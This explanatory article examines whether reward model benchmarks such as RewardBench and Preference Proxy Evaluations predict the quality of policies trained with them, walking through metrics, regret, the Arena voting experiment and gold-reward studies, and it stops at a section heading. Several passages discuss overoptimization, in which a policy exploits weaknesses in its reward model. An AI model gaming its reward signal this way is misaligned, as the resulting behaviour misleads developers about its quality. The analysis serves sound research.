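# Do reward model benchmarks predict the policies that reward models produce?

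## What a reward model benchmark is supposed to predict

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a score for how good an answer to a question is, instead of text. Developers use these scores to improve other language models, mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage used for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model being improved is called the policy. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with answers of known quality, and it ranks reward models by how often they score the better answer higher. People use the ranking to choose a reward model, assuming that a higher-ranked one will produce a better policy. Since 2024, several research groups have tested that assumption, and their results often disagree.

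### How a reward model learns to score

Training starts from comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers far more reliably than they can score either one. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The labeller is often a person, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic checks and other language models also supply labels. The developer then takes a copy of a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights until the chosen answers tend to outscore the rejected ones.

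The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 82% that the labeller picks the first answer. Training minimizes the loss log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over the pairs. If the labeller picked the first answer, the loss on this pair is 0.20, and the next update changes the scores only slightly. If the labeller picked the second, the loss is 1.70, and the update lowers the first score and raises the second.

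Add 10 to both scores and the probability is still 82%. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models have no common scale. (Malik and colleagues convert scores to ranks before comparing reward models for just this reason.)

Some newer reward models are generative, meaning they write out their judgement as text, often after some reasoning. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, a survey of the benchmarks, Wang (2025) rates these as more robust but very slow, and describes plain scoring models as the only kind fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning.

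### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which does not change the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, 2.1, 1.9 and −0.4, the user sees the second. The user would still see it if it scored 21, because the size of its lead does not affect the selection.

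RLHF changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, and the reward model scores them. A policy gradient algorithm then raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, and lowers the probability of answers that score below it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, also limits how far each update can move the policy.

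Over many updates this process drifts toward whatever scores highest, including bad answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

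Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the policy at the start. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average, over the trained policy's own answers, of the log of how many times more probable each answer has become. An answer with 20 times its original probability contributes about 3 nats. Malik and colleagues use β = 0.05 in their PPO experiments, so the penalty for 3 nats is 0.15 points of reward.

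Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reinforcement learning loop. It trains the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting policy's. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model, but one can be used to label which answer in each pair is preferred. Some studies also call that RLHF.

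Developers still use reward models. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they now often train on the result of that check instead. But *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, puts RLHF before its separate stages for mathematics, code and software engineering, on the grounds that RLHF reduces verbosity and repetition and so leaves more room for reasoning within a limited answer length.

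### From labelled answers to a leaderboard

Until 2024, most developers tested reward models on held-out pairs from the same few preference datasets used for training. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that labellers disagree so often on those pairs that accuracy peaks between 60 and 70%. The paper introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the chosen answer is better for a verifiable reason. For example, a working program may be paired with the same program containing a bug, or a refusal with instructions for something dangerous. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, so guessing gives 50%.

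Accuracy discards the margin. A chosen answer that leads by 0.01 counts exactly as much as one that leads by 5.

Lambert and colleagues ranked reward models by averaging scores within each of four main sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, 2,985 prompts in all) and then across sections, with older preference datasets added as a fifth section at half weight. The leading reward model in their paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the main sections and 74.3 on the older data, for an overall score of 89.0. The runner-up scored 85.7 overall. About three quarters of that gap came from Chat Hard, a section of trick questions where the leader was 11 points ahead. The runner-up was slightly better on ordinary chat, so a developer who cared mostly about ordinary chat might have had reason to rank it first.

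Wang counts more than 100 models on the leaderboard and reports that the top score rose from 86% at the launch in March 2024 to over 95% that December, which Wang takes to be roughly the accuracy of the labels themselves. Harder benchmarks followed, such as RewardBench 2, which mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so that guessing scores 25%. But the measure has stayed much the same. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) still describes ranking accuracy as the main way benchmarks evaluate reward models.

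A reward model is meant to produce a good language model through RLHF, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "ultimate test". Running that test takes far more compute than running a benchmark. Malik and colleagues ran their benchmark on more than 160 models in about 30 GPU hours, while each of their PPO runs occupied 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU hours. One PPO run therefore used about 4,000 times as many GPU hours as scoring one model on the benchmark did on average. They had trained around 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters, and a PPO run for each would have taken about 92,000 GPU hours, more than the 55,000 that the whole project used. They made 17 runs. Someone comparing dozens of reward models needs a substitute that takes less compute, and benchmark accuracy is the obvious one.

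When the RewardBench leaderboard launched, Lambert and colleagues named a crucial next step as studying the link between its scores and usefulness in RLHF, which was still an open question. Later that year, Frick and colleagues found that among strong reward models, the RewardBench ranking was negatively correlated with the votes of human users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the resulting policy. One plausible cause of the gap is that benchmark answers are fixed in advance and often contain deliberately planted errors, whereas in training a reward model has to score whatever the policy currently writes.

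### How a validation study works

A study that checks a benchmark against actual use has roughly these steps:

1. Choose a set of reward models. Cost keeps the set small, and it matters a good deal whether the set runs from terrible to excellent or contains only models near the top of the leaderboard.
2. Score each of them on the benchmark.
3. Optimize the same starting policy with each reward model, by best-of-n or by training. Prompts, algorithm and settings stay the same throughout, so that differences in the result come from the reward model and from chance.
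4. Measure the outcome. Studies use human votes, scores on standard tasks, the verdicts of another language model, or a "gold" reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth.
5. Correlate the list of benchmark scores with the list of outcomes.

Each reward model counts as one data point in that last step, so a study of nine reward models has nine data points, however many prompts and votes went into measuring each model.

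### Correlation and the cost of a bad choice

Most studies report their result as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. With benchmark accuracies aᵢ and policy qualities qᵢ, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(q_i - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it registers only whether the two lists have the same order. Take five invented reward models, with benchmark accuracy in percent and policy quality on some 100-point test:

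| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Policy quality | Policy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| B | 92 | 2 | 63 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 3 | 61 | 2 |
| D | 88 | 4 | 60 | 3 |
| E | 51 | 5 | 51 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.49, which would be considered moderately encouraging for a new benchmark. But a developer who trusts the leaderboard picks A and gets the worst policy of the five. Almost all of the correlation comes from E, which accounts for 192 of the 212 in the numerator. E is barely better than a coin flip, so no one would have chosen it. Among the other four reward models, the correlation is −0.62.

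Spearman correlation is less misleading in a set this small. Here it is exactly 0, even though B, C, D and E are in perfect order, and with five untied models it can't be higher than 0 if the top one trains the worst policy. In larger sets, though, the rank correlation can be respectable even when the top model trains the worst policy. The maximum for n models is then 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.4 for nine models and 0.67 for seventeen, the sizes of the training experiments by Frick and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, respectively.

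A developer who is about to train one policy has a narrower interest than either coefficient captures: how much worse will the result be than if the choice had been the best one available? That quantity is the regret of picking the top-ranked model,

$$\text{regret} = \max_k q_k - q_{k^*}$$

where k* is the model with the highest benchmark score. In the example it is 63 − 50 = 13 points. Picking one of the five at random would cost 6 points on average, so on this measure the leaderboard is worse than no leaderboard. (Policy regret, despite the similar name, is something else: it compares training on a reward model with training on the true reward.)

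The measure comes from offline reinforcement learning, where researchers have to choose among policies without first trying them out. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this problem in healthcare, where trying out a bad policy could harm patients. It reports both rank correlation and regret, and treats regret as the final test of whether the selection worked. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *π2vec* (2023) use the same two measures. When more than one trial is possible, regret@k measures the loss that remains after trying the k top-ranked candidates and keeping the best. In the example, regret@2 is zero because B, the best candidate, is ranked second, so a developer with the budget for two training runs would have found it.

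Regret can also be large in practice. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that averaged 54.5 over nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The best policy averaged 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Choosing the top-scoring reward model would therefore have lost nearly all of the available improvement. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the top-scoring reward model's base model and the policy.

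Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on only two of the measured outcomes. The best result in a noisy set is usually partly luck, so even a perfect benchmark will show some regret, and a difference of a point or less between two policies may be chance. Regret is best reported alongside a correlation and an estimate of how much the outcome would vary if the same training were repeated.

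## Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models tested by human votes

In October 2024, Frick and colleagues at UC Berkeley released Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a reward model benchmark. To test whether its scores were predictive, they trained nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two unnamed language models. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark scores and those votes. Later work has relied on this result, but much of it depends on two reward models that some of the same authors had built.

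### The two test sets

The first test set comes from Chatbot Arena, where a user types a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one or declares a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these "battles" among 20 strong language models, so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 battles. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, with a little over half in English. Each pair is labeled with the vote of the user who wrote the prompt, and no expert or language model checked these votes.

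The second set has answers that a program can mark right or wrong. It contains 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (hard science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instruction following that a program can check). Four language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, wrote 32 answers to each prompt they received. Frick and colleagues generally dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were correct, because almost any choice among those answers would give the same result. That left 81,760 answers.

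The same language model wrote all 32 answers to a prompt, and no errors were inserted deliberately, so the set is closer to RLHF than RewardBench is.

### What the metrics measure

Accuracy on the votes is the share of battles, excluding ties, in which the reward model scores the user's preferred answer higher. Individual votes are hard to predict. The best reward model reached 66.6%, and an ensemble of large language model judges reached only 68.6%. On the correctness set, accuracy is measured on five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

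The area under the ROC curve uses all 32 answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1.

A best-of-k curve shows how well best-of-n selection works as the number of candidates grows. Let S_k be a random sample of k answers to a prompt, and let g(y) be 1 if answer y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The height of the curve at k is

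$$\mathbb{E}_{S_k}\left[g(\hat y_k)\right], \qquad \hat y_k = \arg\max_{y \in S_k} r(x,y)$$

which is the chance that the reward model's favourite among k answers is correct. Frick and colleagues take three numbers from the curve: its highest point, its value at k = 32, and a loss,

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\mathbb{E}_{S_k}\left[\left(g(\hat y_k) - \max_{y \in S_k} g(y)\right)^2\right]$$

Since g is always 0 or 1, the squared term equals 1 exactly when the sample contained a correct answer and the reward model ranked a wrong one first. The loss is therefore how often this happens, averaged over all values of k.

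Scores don't always rise as k grows. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward had a peak score that averaged 56.5% over the five benchmarks, but its average at k = 32 was only 46.2%. Adding candidates makes the sample more likely to contain a correct answer, but also a wrong one that the reward model badly overrates. This is overoptimization, and it happens here without any training.

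Model-ranking correlation is a much coarser measure than accuracy. Frick and colleagues use the reward model to pick the winner of each battle, rank the 20 language models by the results, and compute the Spearman correlation with the ranking from the human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of votes, the lowest among the nine reward models in the training experiment, yet its model-ranking correlation of 0.95 was the highest of the nine. A reward model can score well on ranking despite low accuracy because each language model appears in about 1,600 battles, so errors that don't favour any particular model mostly cancel out, although a small but consistent bias toward one model's style does not.

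### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant from Meta. Frick and colleagues chose nine popular general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. A developer in September 2024 could reasonably have picked any of them.

The training went as follows:

1. Collect 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from the pool of Chatbot Arena battles, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the training part of MATH.
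2. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the starting policy, which gives 128,000 answers.
3. Have each reward model score all of them.
4. Build a separate set of 8,000 pairs for each reward model. Its top-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank becomes the rejected one. The drawn rank is the same for all nine reward models.
5. Train a fresh copy of the policy on each set with offline DPO.

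The rejected answer is close to a random pick from the rest, so the nine training sets differ mainly in which of the 16 answers the reward model ranked first. The experiment therefore tests best-of-16 selection followed by training the policy on the selected answers. Unlike in PPO, the policy doesn't write new answers during training for the reward model to score.

Voting ran from 10 to 16 September 2024. Voters compared twelve models, the nine trained ones and three untrained Llama models, and each pair of models received about 190 votes. The paper gives 6,120 as the number of people who cast these votes, but it gives the same number for the people behind the 16,038 benchmark pairs, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. Arena scores come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

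| Reward model used | Arena score | 95% interval | Style-controlled score | Accuracy on votes (%) | Accuracy on correctness set (%) | Model-ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 | – | – | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 | 66.6 | 69 | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 | 64.6 | 62 | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 | 62.1 | 60 | 0.76 |
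| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 | 59.1 | 64 | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 | 60.6 | 61 | 0.89 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 | 62.4 | 61 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 56.6 | 56 | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 61.0 | 63 | 0.76 |
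| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 | 59.3 | 61 | 0.86 |

Athene-RM-70B raised the policy's score from 1178 to 1216. In a direct comparison, the improved policy would win about 55% of the votes against the original. The gain brought the 8-billion-parameter policy within 12 points of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

Four reward models didn't improve the policy, leaving its score between 1172 and 1176, at or slightly below where it started. The drops are well within the noise of the votes, so there is no good evidence that these reward models did harm. ArmoRM's gain of 11 points is doubtful because its interval overlaps that of the untrained model. The other four of the nine well-regarded reward models produced a clear improvement.

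Larger reward models did not consistently perform better. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, finished last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

### Which metrics predicted the votes

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores. The headline correlation of 0.77 is the highest that the benchmark's evaluations reached, while the overall accuracies in the table have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores. The regret of picking the top-ranked reward model, which is the measure that matters most to someone choosing one, was zero because Athene-RM-70B had the highest accuracy on both test sets and produced the best policy.

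Model-ranking correlation was almost uncorrelated with the Arena score (−0.05) across the nine reward models in the table. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy measures whether the reward model gets each pair right, while a ranking of 20 models averages that information away. DPO trains on individual pairs, so a reward model whose errors cancel out over 1,600 battles still supplies thousands of wrong labels. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the LMArena blog post that accompanied the paper, concludes that accuracy may suit training, which requires ranking individual answers, while model-ranking correlation may suit evaluation, which requires ranking models.

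The correctness set predicted the Arena scores less well overall. Mean accuracy on it correlates with those scores at 0.60, and mean best-of-k performance at 0.59. MATH was the best predictor of the set's five parts, with a correlation of 0.75 for accuracy alone. The area under the ROC curve was the most consistent predictor across the parts. Frick and colleagues expected correctness to be the weaker guide, since people do not always prefer the correct answer. They also caution that the experiment may not have shown the value of the best-of-k metrics, because it used offline DPO, which carries less risk of overoptimization than other methods. The metrics might be more useful for PPO.

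RewardBench was the worst predictor, with a negative correlation, meaning that the reward models it ranked higher tended to produce worse policies. ArmoRM, which ranked first in the RewardBench paper, produced a policy 27 points below the best.

This comparison is somewhat biased against RewardBench. Frick and colleagues chose the reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which leaves little variation in those scores to correlate with anything. They did not select on PPE accuracy, which ranges from 56.6% to 66.6% across the nine models. The result is therefore good evidence that RewardBench couldn't separate strong reward models in late 2024, but much weaker evidence that PPE is the better benchmark across the full range of reward models.

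Preference Proxy Evaluations also computed many correlations. It tried seven metrics in seven categories of prompt on the votes, and five metrics on five benchmarks on the correctness set, which makes at least 74 correlations with the same nine Arena scores. The highest of 74 will look high even if none of the metrics is much use. In the paper's favour, accuracy is the metric most people would have named in advance. But there was no second set of policies on which to check the choice, and with nine data points the uncertainty around 0.77 is wide.

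### Why the weakest category might matter

A reward model with a good average can still be poor at some kinds of prompt. To see whether that matters, Frick and colleagues took six categories of the vote data: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and comparisons between similar answers. They rescaled the scores in each category to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then they summarized each reward model by a quantile of its six scores, and varied that quantile from the minimum to the maximum.

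For nearly every metric, the correlation with the Arena scores rose as the quantile fell. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80, near the lowest quantile. A reward model's results on its worst categories therefore predicted the Arena scores slightly better than its average result did. Frick and colleagues propose that a reward model has to be robust on every kind of input, because the policy can exploit any weak domain during training.

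Nemotron fits this account. It ranked joint third of the nine at instruction following and fourth at mathematics, but eighth at coding and on similar answers. Its average was respectable, but its policy came last. OffsetBias is an exception, since it trained the fourth-best policy even though its average and minimum were both poor. It ranked seventh or eighth in all six categories. A possible clue is that OffsetBias was the most accurate reward model on the correctness set at telling working code from broken code.

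The proposed mechanism, in which the policy exploits the reward model's weaknesses, also fits the experiment poorly. To exploit a weakness, a policy has to search for answers that the reward model overrates, which it can only do if it keeps writing new answers and getting them scored. Offline DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, so at most, the reward model's top pick out of 16 answers is already a mistake. A simpler explanation seems more likely here: a reward model that is bad at coding supplies bad coding pairs, the policy learns from them, and users who ask for code vote against it. Exploitation could well matter more under PPO, but this study has no data on that. With only nine reward models, a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is also small enough to be chance.

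### One website supplied the prompts, the pairs and the votes

Seven of every eight training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, as did the benchmark's 16,038 pairs and the final votes. The Arena training prompts and the benchmark pairs were drawn from the same pool of 50,000 battles. Frick and colleagues state that none of the MMLU-Pro and MATH training prompts appears in PPE, but they don't say whether the same is true of the 7,000 Arena prompts.

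The experiment supports only the claim that a reward model that agrees with Arena users about Arena prompts tends to train a policy they like. That isn't trivial, since four of the nine reward models failed to train such a policy. But a hospital that wants a careful assistant for its staff has different users and prompts, so the 0.77 may not carry over. If Arena users have unusual tastes, a reward model that shares them will score higher on the benchmark, and its policy will also get more votes.

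One such taste is a preference for long answers. The paper includes a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently just picks the longer answer, since it is right in only 6% of the battles that the shorter answer won. Over all battles it agrees with 59.8% of the votes, which beats three of the nine reward models, including Nemotron. On the correctness set it scores 46%, which is worse than guessing. So accuracy on the votes partly measures agreement with people who like long answers.

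To check how much style explains the results, Frick and colleagues refitted the Bradley–Terry model with answer length and markdown formatting as extra variables, so that the scores reflect user preferences apart from these. Athene-RM-70B's gain over the untrained model shrank from 38 points to 32, and Athene-RM-8B's from 31 to 26. The order of the policies barely changed, and no reward model moved from the successful group to the unsuccessful one. The correlations for the vote data fell slightly, while those for the correctness set did not change. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the gains. Style control doesn't correct for other shared tastes, such as a liking for a friendly tone, or for the prompts all coming from one place.

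### The two Athene reward models

The model card for one of the winners, Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*, lists seven developers. Four of them, Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu, are also among the nine authors of PPE. Wang, in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, points out the connection and says it is unclear whether Athene-RM-70B learned from the same kind of data that the benchmark contains. (Wang is not a neutral party either, as first author of the paper that Frick and colleagues cite for Nemotron, the reward model that came last.)

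The votes were blind, so nobody could have favoured the Athene policies on purpose, but training data could still have biased the comparison. If the Athene team trained its reward models on Arena-style votes, those models would have an advantage on the benchmark and a separate advantage in the experiment, and together these would make the benchmark look predictive.

Without these two, the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena score drops from 0.71 to 0.28, and the correlation between mean accuracy on the correctness set and Arena score drops from 0.60 to 0.29. Of the remaining seven reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest accuracy on the votes, and its policy scored 1176. The best policy of the seven scored 1204, so choosing the most accurate reward model would have given a policy 28 points below the best, while choosing at random would have given one 20 points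 below on average. However, InternLM2-7B-Reward, which was used to train the best policy, was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the Skywork model.

Leaving out the top two reward models narrows the range of accuracies, which lowers a correlation even when the relationship is real, as it did for RewardBench. The Athene reward models may simply be better than the rest, in which case a good benchmark should rank them first, and this one did. Still, the other seven are the ones a developer would have needed help with, and overall accuracy offered little. On MATH, however, the correlation falls only from 0.75 to 0.58. That is weak evidence that mathematics is a cleaner test of whether a reward model follows an argument, because it rests on seven data points and a metric picked after the fact.

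### What the authors concede, and later evidence

Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models because of cost. They used one base model and one training method, so they call the result specific to that setup and ask others to repeat the experiment with other methods. They note that an online method such as PPO may cause more overoptimization or need different qualities in a reward model. They also acknowledge that developers may end up training reward models on the benchmark's data, but say that new Arena votes or new checkable benchmarks can replace it. Wang thinks such training is a real risk for the correctness set in particular, because a developer could generate answers to the same five benchmarks, check them automatically, and train on the results. Wang also doubts the value of selecting reward models for tasks where a program can check the answer directly.

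The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, and in its abstract Frick and colleagues repeat that the benchmark is explicitly linked to human preference after RLHF. Some of the paper's caution is missing from later citations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents the successors of the two Skywork reward models that failed to help in this experiment. It cites a strong correlation between PPE scores and RLHF performance and calls PPE a reliable benchmark for real-world evaluation, but doesn't mention there that the evidence comes from nine reward models and offline DPO.

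A later independent test was less favorable to PPE. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting policy separately with two generative reward models that had almost equal accuracy on PPE's human votes (65.2% and 65.1%), and one policy improved while the other collapsed. Their wider results also suggest that the vote data no longer separate the strongest judges. All 20 judges they tested scored between 60.4% and 69.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 62.7%, ranked below Qwen3-14B, a small open model, at 65.2%. Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to be the worse judge of answers. A single user's vote probably contains so much chance and personal taste that differences of a few points no longer track quality.

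Malik and colleagues found that a policy can turn out significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different lineage of language models, and they blame this mismatch for their own worst surprise. The best reward model therefore depends on the training setup and not only on a benchmark score. The same mismatch may have affected the vote experiment. Frick and colleagues trained a Llama model, and three of the four reward models that failed to help it (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, InternLM2-20B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward) come from other families. But InternLM2-7B-Reward, which trained the third-best policy, also comes from another family.

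## Policy regret measured with synthetic gold rewards

The Arena votes showed which of nine policies people preferred, but not how good a policy the same training could have produced with a perfect reward model. Measuring that would require training a policy on people's true preferences, which nobody can write down as a function. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) instead used a gold reward model in place of those preferences. They trained one policy on the gold model and another on an imperfect proxy, then compared the two. The proxy's accuracy predicted the loss from using it fairly well for best-of-n and less well for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy often led to quite different losses.

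### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, introduced the use of a gold model. The main advantage of a gold model is that it can score any number of answers, though it may not score them as people would. The best-of-n part of this study alone needed about 35 million scores.

Wen and colleagues merged eight public preference datasets into 112,400 pairs and set 7,052 of them aside for validation. They made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of labels flipped at random so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and trained a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each version. The flips overlap as much as possible, so a version with 15% of its labels flipped and a version with 5% flipped disagree on only 10% of the pairs.

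Each of the ten reward models then serves as gold once, with the other nine as its proxies. This gives 90 gold–proxy pairs, which are far from independent because they all come from the same ten models. The gold model doesn't need to be trained on the cleanest labels. For example, when the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped is gold, the model trained on clean labels counts as an imperfect proxy.

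Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy and the gold model put in the same order. RewardBench supplies the prompts and answers, while the gold model supplies the labels. The labels therefore contain no mistakes and come from the same model that later judges the policies. The benchmark and the policy evaluation also use the same 2,733 prompts. A real benchmark has none of these advantages, so the correlations below are probably higher than they would be in practice.

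The starting policy was again Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For best-of-n, it generated 1,280 answers to each prompt, far more than the 16 that Frick and colleagues sampled, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. For PPO, Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

Write J(π) for the average gold reward of a policy's answers. If a policy has moved a KL divergence of λ from the starting policy π₀, its regret is

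$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0) < \lambda$$

The maximum and minimum are taken over all policies within the same distance of the initial policy. Regret is 0 for the best of them and 1 for the worst. Wen and colleagues adapted the definition from theoretical work on reinforcement learning, including *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Nobody can compute this regret for a language model, because that would require finding the best and worst policies within a given distance, and the distance itself is hard to control.

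They therefore use a substitute, the normalised drop ratio (NDR). Let π* be the policy optimized against the gold model and π the policy optimized against the proxy, with identical settings. Then

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the starting policy has an average gold reward of 0.2. Training on the gold model raises it to 1.0, and training on the proxy raises it to 0.6. The ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so training on the proxy produced half the gain of training on the gold model.

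A higher ratio means a smaller loss, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means that using the proxy caused no loss, 0 means that optimization did not improve the policy, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse. When Wen and colleagues write that accuracy is positively related to policy regret, they mean that more accurate proxies lead to smaller losses.

Because the ratio divides one gain by another, it isn't affected by differences in the gold models' scales. But it is unstable when the gain from gold training is small. If gold training only raises the average from 0.2 to 0.3, a policy that ends at 0.15 has a ratio of −0.5, and a chance fluctuation of 0.05 in its score shifts the ratio by 0.5. This may partly explain why the PPO results contain more extreme values than the best-of-n results.

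### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

An appendix to the paper gives a second set of PPO correlations for the same reward models, also with no KL penalty.

| Agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO | PPO, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 | 0.484 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 | 0.698 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.398 |
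| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 | 0.516 |

Kendall correlation is the easiest to interpret because it compares outcomes two at a time. The correlation of 0.656 means that the higher accuracy went with the better outcome in about 83% of comparisons. For PPO the figure is 73%, and chance would give 50%.

The mean reciprocal rank is closest to what a developer wants to know. For each gold model, the most accurate proxy scores 1 if its policy ranks first among the nine, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Picking proxies at random would average 0.31. Picking by accuracy did clearly better, but the most accurate proxy often failed to produce the best policy.

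Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak in their abstract, which seems to understate a value of 0.753. They are more concerned that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. Based on the Pearson correlations, accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in outcomes under best-of-n and 41% under PPO.

They expected best-of-n to be more predictable because it only chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes. PPO is lower in both sets of rank correlations. But the two sets of PPO results differ by 0.13 on the Spearman coefficient, almost as much as the 0.14 gap between best-of-n and the main PPO result, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

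The same doubt applies to their test of the KL penalty. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.484 with no penalty to 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05, which they attribute to PPO becoming more local and stable. But that is hardly higher than the main result of 0.610. The mean reciprocal rank also fell steadily, to 0.375 at a penalty of 0.10, so accuracy became a worse guide to the best policy.

### Which test prompts and answers predict best

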